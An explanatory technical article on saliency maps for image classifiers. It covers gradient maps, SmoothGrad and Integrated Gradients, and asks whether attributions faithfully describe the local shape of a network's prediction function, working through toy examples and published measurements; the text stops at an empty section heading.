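# Saliency maps for image classifiers: do feature attributions recover the local shape of the prediction function?

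## What does a saliency map try to say about a classifier?

A saliency map is a heatmap with the same layout as an image classifier's input. The colour at each position shows how much that part of the image mattered to the classifier's output. If a network labels a photograph "horse", the map might be bright over the horse's head and dark over the grass. Developers use these maps to check what a network has learned, and users look at them to decide whether to trust a particular answer. The term also has an older, largely unrelated use in vision research, where a saliency map predicts which parts of a scene people look at first. Researchers compare those predictions with recordings of eye movements.

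Most of the difficulty comes from the word "mattered", which can be defined precisely in several ways. These definitions can give quite different maps of the same photograph.

### The classifier as a function

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network typical of its time, which takes 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all, and sorts images into 1,000 classes. For each class c, the network computes a raw score z_c, called a logit. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one: p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k), where the sum runs over all classes k. For any one class, the network gives a function f that takes an image x and returns a single number. A saliency map is meant to describe this function, called the prediction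 function.

The single number can be the logit or the probability, and the choice affects the map. Suppose the logits are 2 for "horse", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "car". Softmax gives "horse" a probability of 0.67. If the "dog" logit falls to −1 and the other two stay the same, the probability of "horse" rises to 0.84. A map of the probability therefore mixes evidence for a horse with evidence against a dog. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred raw scores when they generated images to illustrate a class. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also takes f to be the logit. Zeiler and Fergus tracked the probability, so two maps labelled "horse" may describe different functions.

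A feature is any unit of the image that receives a score, such as a pixel, a square patch, or a segment like an ear. A feature attribution is a vector φ(f, x) with one score per feature. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as any mapping from an input and a model to such a vector. Here f is the model's output for one class, so the vector depends on the class as well as the model and the image. A photograph of a dog with a ball has one attribution for "pomeranian" and another for "tennis ball". A saliency map is this vector drawn as a heatmap, often with red for features that raise the class's output and blue for features that lower it.

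The definition is so broad that a method returning random numbers would satisfy it. All of a saliency map's content comes from what its scores are supposed to mean.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A reader can interpret a heatmap as showing each pixel's sensitivity or its contribution. Sensitivity is how the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, and contribution is how much of the score the pixel accounts for.

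A linear score shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Let f(x) = w·x = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …, with a fixed weight for each feature. The sensitivity of feature i is its weight w_i, and its contribution is w_i·x_i, the term it adds to the sum. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments that grow into a capital of C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, with $100,000 invested in x1 and $1,000 in x2. An extra dollar adds $10 to the capital if invested in x2, but $1.05 if invested in x1. Yet x1 accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000, and x2 for $10,000. Sensitivity and contribution therefore rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the two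 quantities also have different units. Sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is in units of output.

A pixel's contribution also has to be measured against what the image would be without that pixel, but a pixel can't simply be left out of a photograph. The usual solution is a baseline x′, a reference input such as an all-black image that stands for the absence of features. In a linear model, pixel i then contributes w_i·(x_i − x′_i), which *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) describes as the distance from the reference point times the sensitivity. These contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. They also depend on the baseline, so a black pixel contributes nothing with a black baseline, however large its weight, but can have one of the largest contributions in the image with a white one.

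The literature uses "local" and "global" in two different senses. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" and contributions "global". *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* uses "local" for an explanation of one input and "global" for an account of the model's whole strategy, and in that sense both quantities are local. The terms "sensitivity" and "contribution" avoid this ambiguity.

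Researchers disagree somewhat about whether sensitivities or contributions should count as explanations. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, hold that sensitivity, strictly speaking, does not explain a prediction, because it describes how the function varies near the input but not why it has its value there. Ancona and colleagues lean toward the same view. That seems right when the question is why the score is so high. But a chemist who wants to know how to alter a compound so that a model stops predicting that it is toxic needs the sensitivities and would get little from the contributions.

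### Local shape

A linear model's weights are the same for every image, but a neural network's slopes change from one image to the next and can change within a short distance of a single image. Anyone describing the prediction function therefore has to state where the description applies.

Suppose we vary the brightness t of one pixel in a photograph from 0 (black) to 1 (white), keep everything else fixed, and find that the classifier's score is g(t) = 2t − t². If the pixel in the photograph is mid-grey, at t = 0.5, the score is 0.75 and the slope of the curve is 1. The second derivative is −2, so the slope falls as the pixel gets brighter. The tangent line at this point is 0.75 + (t − 0.5), which differs from the score by exactly (t − 0.5)². The error is at most 0.01 if the brightness changes by no more than 0.1, but at white the line gives 1.25 while the true score is 1.

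A line with slope 1 approximates this curve very well over a short stretch but poorly over a long one. For any curve whose second derivative never exceeds M in size, the tangent line is off by at most M·h²/2 at distance h from the point where it touches the curve. The more a curve bends, the narrower the region where a straight line fits well. The function's local shape consists of its height, slope, bend and the width over which a line fits. The same idea applies to images, although the function can't be drawn because it has a slope for every feature and a second derivative for every pair of features.

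The width refers to a neighbourhood, meaning the set or distribution of altered images over which an explanation is meant to hold. It might contain only images with changes too small to see, or every image made by blanking out patches, including some that look nothing like a photograph. A heatmap alone does not show which neighbourhood was used. Sarpong and Commey count the neighbourhood among the choices that give an attribution its meaning, and conclude that no method is free of assumptions.

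Slope alone can also be misleading. The curve g reaches its maximum at t = 1, where its slope is zero, so a sensitivity map would leave this pixel blank even though turning it black would remove the entire score.

A small example with two features brings these difficulties together, and it is simple enough to work through by hand with each method:

f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x1·x2

The input is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). At the input, min(x1, 1) equals 1 and the product term equals 0.5·2·1 = 1, so f = 2. At the baseline, f = 0. The term min(x1, 1) rises with x1 until x1 reaches 1 and then stays level, as a detector might respond fully to a clear edge and no more strongly to a clearer one. The corner at x1 = 1 is one unit from the input, so only a large enough neighbourhood of the input contains it. An attribution for this score gives one number to each feature, but it isn't obvious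 how to divide the product term between them, because it vanishes when either feature is zero.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a model has to follow the model's prediction function, at least in the neighbourhood where the explanation is supposed to hold. A program that outlined horses in photographs without ever running the classifier could produce excellent-looking heatmaps. But nobody could learn anything about the classifier from them, because they would stay the same whatever the classifier computed.

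Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reaches its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They write about language models, but the best-known example of the distinction comes from images.

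Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an earlier technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses accurately. The neural network's heatmaps were bright on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small text tag naming the picture's source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" prediction and left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse". The researchers call this reliance on the tag a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its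 trainer's reactions.

The map for the Fisher vector model highlighted a line of text in the corner of the image. That looks absurd, but it is faithful to the model, whereas a map highlighting the horse would have been plausible but unfaithful. The heatmap alone only raised the suspicion that the model relied on the text, and the cutting and pasting confirmed it.

Newer classifiers also use such shortcuts. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a deep network, VGG16, that uses watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise the class "carton". *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) planted the cue deliberately, adding a watermark to photographs of faces and usually making it bolder when the person was smiling. The heatmaps showed the bold watermark as strong evidence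 for "smiling", and for some faces the shape of the mouth seemed to play no part. Accuracy on test images from the same source does not reveal these shortcuts, because they work on those images too.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people are poor judges of faithfulness because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. When people rate heatmaps, they are rating plausibility. Even a measured benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it, since sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, yet the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached its answers. They worry most about cases like a judge who reads an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending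 and takes it for the model's actual grounds, where a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation, so it will always differ from the model on some input. A method may be faithful enough in one region of inputs and useless in another, as with the line fitted to g(t). "What the model does" is also ambiguous. Two networks can compute the same function by different internal steps, and a method that only alters inputs and records outputs cannot distinguish them. Agreement with the prediction function is thus a minimum standard. There is no settled way to check even that, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

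### Early work

The idea of explaining one decision by slopes goes back at least to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009). Most methods then reported which inputs were useful across a whole dataset. The paper defined an explanation vector for a single input as the gradient, or list of slopes, of the predicted class probability at that input. In a model that predicted whether chemicals cause mutations, these vectors showed that a chemical group called an epoxide generally raised the predicted risk but had almost no effect in steroids. Chemists already knew about this exception, but an average over the dataset would have hidden it.

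Baehrens and colleagues also tried 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits. The vector for a "two" showed which strokes to add or remove to make it an "eight". The classifier, a support vector machine, gave labels without probabilities, so the researchers fitted a second classifier to imitate it and took the slopes from that. The two disagreed on only 2% of the test images, but classifiers that agree on labels can still have different slopes, and strictly the pictures describe the imitation. At peaks, where the gradient is zero, the researchers proposed using second derivatives, which can identify the direction that matters most but not which way to move along it. Second derivatives also fail where the function is completely flat.

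Two papers from late 2013 applied such maps to large neural networks. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output to test whether the network was using the object or its surroundings. When the square covered a dog's face, the output changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. Simonyan and colleagues computed the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel and called the result a class saliency map.

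Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the steepest slopes to lie on the object, and used their maps to locate objects in a public competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, which is respectable for a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which was given object locations during training, reached 29.9%. The result is harder to interpret as evidence about the maps, because the competition rewarded maps that fell on the object. A faithful map of the Fisher vector model, for example, would have scored worse for marking the source tag.

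## What does the gradient reveal about the prediction near an image?

The gradient of a class score is the list of its slopes, one for each number in the image. Calculus fixes exactly what it describes, which is more than most saliency maps can offer. If δ is a small change to the image x, the first-order Taylor expansion of the score is

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ, where g = ∇f(x).

The right-hand side is linear in δ, with the gradient g as its weights, so near x the network behaves roughly like a linear model. Simonyan and colleagues used this approximation to justify their class saliency map, since a small change to a pixel with a steep slope moves the score a lot.

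The theorem guarantees only that the expansion's error shrinks faster than δ as δ approaches zero. It does not establish how small δ must be for the error to be acceptable.

### From slopes to a heatmap

To make the map, a developer runs the network on the image, picks the logit of one class and applies backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives layer by layer from the output back to the input. Training uses the same algorithm to find derivatives with respect to the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and a single backward pass gives the derivative of the logit with respect to every pixel value. Simonyan and colleagues then took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest across the three colour channels at each pixel, and averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

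Each of these steps discards information. Choosing one logit leaves out the competing classes, so a pixel that raises the "horse" and "dog" logits equally looks important on the horse map even though it doesn't help distinguish the two. The gradient of the difference between the two logits would be zero at that pixel.

Taking absolute values hides whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score, so slopes of 3 and −3 look identical. But keeping the signs isn't always better. Smilkov and colleagues point out in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that a dark ball on a bright background tends to get negative slopes, while a white ball on a dark background tends to get positive ones, although both are evidence for "ball". They found signs useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, and absolute values clearer for colour photographs.

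Combining the colours can also mislead. Suppose a pixel's slopes for red, green and blue are 2, −2 and 0. The maximum rule gives it a score of 2, but brightening the pixel equally in all three colours leaves the class score unchanged. Adding the signed slopes would give 0 and hide the network's sensitivity to hue. Finally, a few pixels usually have far steeper slopes than the rest, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile to make the others visible. The capped map no longer shows how concentrated the sensitivity was.

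### How far the straight line holds

Many image classifiers use the ReLU function, max(0, z), in their internal units. Each unit either passes on its input z unchanged or outputs zero. As long as the same units output zero, the whole network is a linear function of the image plus a constant. The space of images therefore divides into regions, and within each region the gradient describes exactly how the network's output changes.

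Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show that each region is a convex polyhedron, since every unit contributes one flat boundary. A unit with input z_j switches at a distance of |z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖ from the image, and the smallest such distance over all units is the distance to the edge of the region. They found a median distance to the edge of 0.0006 for a four-layer network that recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of that size, even if confined to one pixel, is less than a sixth of one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different region.

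Larger networks have more boundaries between linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in an untrained network the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units.

These distances make the gradient look worse than it is, because crossing a boundary switches one unit among thousands and may barely alter the slopes. A better test is to move away from the image and compare the network's response with the linear prediction. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Local Is Local Enough?* for seven trained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Some were convolutional networks and others vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process them together. For each of 1,000 photographs, they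 tried 2,048 random directions and recorded the point at which the embedding's average movement departed from the linear prediction by more than 10% in squared length or direction.

Distances here are in gray levels, where one gray level is a root-mean-square change of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. With a tolerance of 10%, the median distance at which the gradient's prediction failed ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 gray levels across the seven encoders, and from 0.12 to 0.16 for the three trained as ordinary classifiers. For comparison, rounding pixel values to whole steps introduces an error of about 0.29. With a tolerance of 50%, the medians ranged from 0.17 to 1.23. The prediction held only slightly farther for smooth, blurry changes than for random speckle. It failed sooner along the direction in which the encoder was most sensitive, where the median for four of the seven encoders was at or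 below 0.0066 gray levels, the smallest distance measured.

Graying out one 16-by-16 patch of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, where the patch's values lie 100 levels from gray, changes the image by about 7 gray levels (root mean square over all pixels). Szymkowiak and colleagues did not test edits of this kind, but this change is more than 20 times their longest median distance, so the gradient gives little basis for predicting its effect.

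A saliency map concerns a single logit, though, and one logit might stay close to linear over a longer distance than the whole embedding does. Szymkowiak and colleagues provide some evidence from tests of DeepFool on four ImageNet classifiers. DeepFool looks for small changes to an image that alter the network's label. It treats the classifier as linear and steps just past the nearest predicted boundary between classes. If the linear prediction were right, the first step would always change the label, but it did so for 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier. The steps were tiny, with medians of 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels. The prediction was moderately wrong but still informative, since the gap between the two class scores typically moved by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount.

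They also tested ODIN, which slightly changes an image to raise the network's top probability and so help detect unfamiliar images. At ODIN's step of 0.357 gray levels, the logarithm of that probability typically changed by only 31% to 64% of the amount predicted from the gradient, but it changed in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images. This was an easy test because ODIN moves every pixel in the direction given by its own slope. Errors at individual pixels can also cancel in the total, so the result does not establish that each pixel's sign is right.

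### Saturation and gradient times input

The two-feature score f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x1·x2 shows a different weakness. At the input (2, 1), the term min(x1, 1) is flat, so only the product term contributes to the gradient. The slope is 0.5·x2 = 0.5 for the first feature and 0.5·x1 = 1 for the second, so a gradient map would show the second feature as twice as important as the first.

Yet setting the first feature to zero drops the score from 2 to 0, while the linear approximation predicts a drop to 1. The difference comes from min(x1, 1), which adds 1 to the score but has saturated, so it no longer responds to small changes in x1. Smilkov and colleagues list saturation among the reasons a raw gradient can understate an important feature. Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline to the image.

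A simpler remedy, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Setting δ = −x in the Taylor expansion moves every feature to zero. If the linear approximation held all the way there, removing feature i would lower the score by g_i·x_i. In a linear model, this product equals the feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. For the toy score, gradient times input gives (0.5·2, 1·1) = (1, 1).

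These scores add up to 2, which equals f only by coincidence. They leave out the saturated term, worth 1, and count the product term, also worth 1, twice (once for each feature). At the input (3, 1), f is 2.5, but gradient times input gives (1.5, 1.5), which adds up to 3.

Inside one region of a ReLU network, the score is g·x + b, where b collects the effects of the network's constants, called biases. The products g_i·x_i therefore add up to the score minus b, or to exactly the score if the network has no biases. Gradient times input thus turns sensitivities into something like contributions, but it does not correct for saturation. For example, a ReLU network can compute min(x1, 1) as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1), and when x1 is above 1, this term is constant and goes entirely into b.

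The multiplication also has drawbacks. It ties the map to a baseline of zero, and what zero means depends on how the developer prepared the images. Simonyan and colleagues first subtracted the average of the training images, so for their network zero meant an average colour rather than black.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also adds the photograph's own detail to the map. Smilkov and colleagues note that the product often looks sharper than the gradient alone, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) show this with a calculation for a linear model with random weights. The gradient looks like static, but multiplying it by the input gives a noisy version of the photograph in which the object is recognisable, even though the model has learned nothing.

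### Why raw maps look grainy

Gradient maps of real classifiers often look speckled, with steep slopes at pixels scattered over the object and some of the background. Backpropagation returns the same slopes every time, correct up to rounding, so the speckle is a property of the prediction function, even though it is commonly called noise.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical account of one source of noise in gradients. It starts with networks that have one input number, one output number and 200 ReLU units in each layer, all with random weights, and plots their slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope changes gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembles white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

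Gradients at different inputs become less correlated as a network gets deeper because each gradient is a sum over the paths that pass only through active units. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input activates half the units in each layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both of two typical inputs. Half the units active for one input are then also active for the other, so the share of common paths halves with every layer. After L layers the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, which is below a thousandth for ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. With the usual rescaling between layers, it falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

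This theory covers fully connected networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured a different quantity, the distance over which the linear prediction holds, but their results complicate that expectation. In untrained residual networks of 8 to 218 layers, this distance shrank in inverse proportion to depth, roughly as the theory suggests. After training, it was nearly the same at every depth. In larger networks, training shortened it from 13.2 gray levels to 0.12 for ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network, and from 6.9 to 0.16 for the vision transformer ViT-S/16. The distance was 2.5 to 3.2 times as long in a smaller residual network trained on shuffled labels as in one trained on the true labels. The rapidly changing slopes in a trained classifier therefore depend partly on what it learned, not only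 on its random starting weights.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why neighbouring pixels in one map differ so much in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that in images, where nearby pixels tend to have similar values, sharp transitions in the prediction function appear as fine grain in its gradient map. They tested this by replacing ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with rounded versions of it and training otherwise identical convolutional networks. Rounder corners produced smoother maps. On Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs, the maps' average spatial frequency fell from 0.390 to 0.202 on the paper's scale. The theorem behind their argument rests on idealised assumptions, but the experiment isolates the cause well because only the corner changed.

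Other patterns come from how convolutional networks shrink an image. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two pixels at a time, so different pixels are multiplied by different weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16-by-16 image of ones and a 2-by-2 kernel whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. In the gradient of the summed output, every block of four pixels has three slopes of 1 and one of −1, which makes a regular pattern even though the image is uniform.

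Some common layers give certain positions no gradient at all. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain 1-by-1 convolutions with a stride of 2. These use only one position in four, so the other three receive no gradient through that layer. According to *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020), such checkerboard patterns appear in the gradients of image classifiers generally, since most classifiers shrink the image with strided layers. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, has a similar effect. In the derivative given by Simonyan and colleagues, the position with the largest value receives the whole gradient and the others receive none.

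Gradient maps from vision transformers can show a patchwork of squares. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and multiplies each one by the same matrix E. By the chain rule, the slopes within a square equal the transpose of E times the gradient arriving at that square. Each square's pattern is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of E, and nothing makes the patterns match at the edges. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) reports this patchwork in gradient maps from ViT-B/16. Those maps showed how regions of a training image influenced a later prediction, but the gradient passed through the same first layer.

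These grids are hard to interpret. A map that shows the grid is faithful, because the network is more sensitive at some positions than at their neighbours. But the grid comes from the architecture and stays in place when the horse moves one pixel to the left.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed to get rid of the grain by adding noise to the image. Their method, SmoothGrad, works as follows:

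1. Choose a noise level σ, usually 10% to 20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values.
2. Make n copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
3. Compute the gradient of the same class score at each copy.
4. Average the n gradients and draw the result.

They saw little change in the maps beyond n = 50. The random error in an average shrinks as 1/√n, so averaging 50 copies reduces it to about a seventh of the variation between single copies. Bacha and George also used 50 copies, with 10% noise.

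The average has an exact meaning. Define a blurred score f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], the expected score when ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. This blurs the prediction function over neighbouring images, which is quite different from blurring the photograph. Moving the derivative inside the expectation gives

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)],

and SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. The step is valid for ReLU networks because their slopes are bounded and a noisy copy has zero probability of landing exactly on a corner. SmoothGrad is therefore the ordinary gradient of a different function. The same vector is also the slope of a linear model fitted to the score over the noisy copies.

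With σ = 1, the product term of the toy score at (2, 1) still has an average slope of 0.5 in x1 and 1 in x2, because the noise averages to zero. The term min(x1, 1) has slope 1 when the noise pushes x1 below 1, which requires ε1 < −1 and happens with probability 0.16. SmoothGrad therefore gives about (0.66, 1), compared with (0.5, 1) for the plain gradient. It picks up part of the saturated term because some noisy copies fall below the corner at x1 = 1. With σ = 0.1 almost none do, and SmoothGrad gives (0.5, 1), the same as the plain gradient. With σ = 3 it gives about (0.87, 1).

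### Does averaging remove error?

The usual explanation of SmoothGrad is that noise cancels and signal remains. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this explanation, and notes that the result is slightly less local than the plain gradient. The explanation works well for some functions, such as h(t) = t + 0.01·sin(1000t), a straight line with a tiny ripple. The function stays within 0.01 of the line, but its slope, 1 + 10·cos(1000t), swings between −9 and 11. Gaussian blurring multiplies a ripple of frequency ω by exp(−ω²σ²/2), so σ = 0.01 nearly removes the ripple and leaves a slope of 1. This smoothed slope is the better guide to what happens when t increases by 0.5, but the raw slope is far better for an increase of 0.0001.

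The toy score has no ripple. Its slope in x1 is exactly 0.5 at the image and stays 0.5 until x1 falls below 1. The SmoothGrad values of 0.66 and 0.87 are average slopes over wider neighbourhoods, whose size depends on σ, so they are not cleaner estimates of the slope at the image. On a purely linear model, the gradient and SmoothGrad both return the weights, as Adebayo and colleagues show, so the distinction disappears.

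In real classifiers, SmoothGrad averages slopes over noisy copies of the photograph from a wide neighbourhood. Noise of 10% is about 25 gray levels, at least 80 times the median distance over which Szymkowiak and colleagues found the linear prediction to hold. All the copies lie at almost the same distance from the photograph, and none lies close to it, because noise with 150,528 independent values has almost the same total size in every copy. SmoothGrad therefore describes how the network responds to visibly speckled versions of the photograph, and the average doesn't include the slopes at the photograph itself.

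Some of those copies aren't valid images either, because the noise pushes bright pixels above white and dark ones below black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats this as extra noise that SmoothGrad itself introduces, and puts its proportion at up to 12.6%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* advises keeping the copies within the valid range. That is sensible, but the noise is then no longer Gaussian near black and white, so the map is no longer exactly the gradient of f_σ.

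Programs described as SmoothGrad can also differ in whether they take absolute values before or after averaging the gradients. Taking absolute values first keeps positive and negative fluctuations from canceling. For the rippled line, averaging the slopes gives 1, but averaging their absolute values gives about 6.4, which mostly measures the ripple.

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes two related methods: NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both. Both methods average gradients over many slightly different classifiers, so the results are even harder to regard as cleaned-up gradients of the original classifier.

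Mehrpanah and colleagues hold that any smoothing reduces faithfulness. They define an explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradient of the real function and that of its smoothed replacement, summed over the images. They estimate this gap from the change in the maps' average spatial frequency. SmoothGrad lowered that frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 for their small ReLU network and from 0.263 to 0.247 for ResNet-50, but barely changed it for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, from 0.222 to 0.221.

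Their gap shows how much a method has altered the gradient, but it is less convincing as a general measure of faithfulness. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even where its linear prediction fails after a change of a fraction of a gray level. A smoothed gradient might predict the score better over the noisy copies and still have a large gap. If an attribution's meaning depends partly on the neighbourhood, as Sarpong and Commey hold, a SmoothGrad map is incomplete without its σ. Even with σ, the map can be faithful to the blurred score but a poor guide to the slopes at the image.

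It remains unclear how much of the grain in a saliency map reflects features the classifier relies on. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide accurate information. Eight years later, Bacha and George still regarded the question as uncertain, though they smoothed their maps. A clean outline of the object makes a map plausible, but doesn't show that the classifier relies on the highlighted pixels.

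Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest changing the classifier instead of the map. In their network with rounded ReLUs, the plain gradient was already smooth, and SmoothGrad lowered its average frequency only from 0.202 to 0.196. A developer who can choose the activation function before training may get readable maps without averaging. This doesn't help with a classifier already in use, because the smoother network is a different model and its map explains different predictions.

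## What changes when an image is compared with a baseline?

At (2, 1), the gradient of the toy score f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x1·x2 misses the saturated term min(x1, 1). To capture such terms, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along a line that starts at a baseline and ends at the image. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives feature i the score

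IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the image x. With a black baseline, the images along the line are copies of the photograph that brighten from black in proportion to α. The integral is the model's average slope with respect to feature i over these copies, and multiplying it by x_i − x′_i gives the feature's contribution. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024) observe in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* that this average slope is the nonlinear counterpart of a weight in a linear model. If the model is linear, the score is w_i·(x_i − x′_i).

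### Computing the scores

Large networks rarely allow an exact integral, so programs use a sum:

1. Choose a number of steps m.
2. Compute the gradient at the m evenly spaced images x′ + (k/m)·(x − x′), for k = 1 to m.
3. Average the gradients and multiply each feature's average by x_i − x′_i.
4. Check that the scores add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′), and increase m if they don't.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%.

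For the toy score with baseline (0, 0), the line passes through the points (2α, α). The slope in x1 is 1 + 0.5α until x1 reaches 1 at α = 0.5, and 0.5α after that, so its average is 0.75. The slope in x2 is α, which averages 0.5. Multiplying these averages by the distances 2 and 1 gives scores of (1.5, 0.5), which add up to 2, the change in the toy score from the baseline to the input.

The check in step 4 can pass even when the individual scores are wrong. With five steps, the toy scores are (1.4, 0.6), which are both wrong but still add up to exactly 2. The same happens for any odd number of steps. A single step gives (1, 1) because, as Sarpong and Commey note, one-step Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline is gradient times input. Errors that move credit from one feature to another leave the total unchanged, so it is safer to also double m and see whether the individual scores change.

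This matters for real classifiers because their slopes change quickly. A mid-gray photograph lies about 128 gray levels from black, so each of 300 steps between them covers about 0.43 gray levels, roughly three times the median distance over which Szymkowiak and colleagues found the linear prediction to hold for networks trained as classifiers. They measured this around ordinary photographs, not along a line from black. If the distances are similar there, even 300 steps skip over many changes in slope, and the accuracy of the sum depends on those changes averaging out.

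### Why the scores add up

The proof of completeness takes only a few lines. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the classifier's score along the line. This is a function of one number, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus

f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα.

As α increases, feature i moves at the constant rate x_i − x′_i. The chain rule therefore gives

g′(α) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)),

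where the sum runs over all features. Integrating each term separately gives Σ IG_i, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

ReLU networks have corners where the slopes do not exist. This does no harm if the line from the baseline to the image only crosses them, but the line can also run along one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x1, x2) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where every point is a corner. Max-pooling layers can produce ties like this when neighbouring pixels have identical values, and the software's tie-breaking rule then determines which pixel gets the credit.

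Completeness lets us read a score as a share of the prediction, which we can't do with a slope. In a network that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%. Turning the scores into a heatmap often destroys this property. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) add up the scores for a pixel's three colours, take the absolute value and cap the largest results. These are sensible ways to make the map easier to see, but the brightness values no longer add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

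### Two correct rankings

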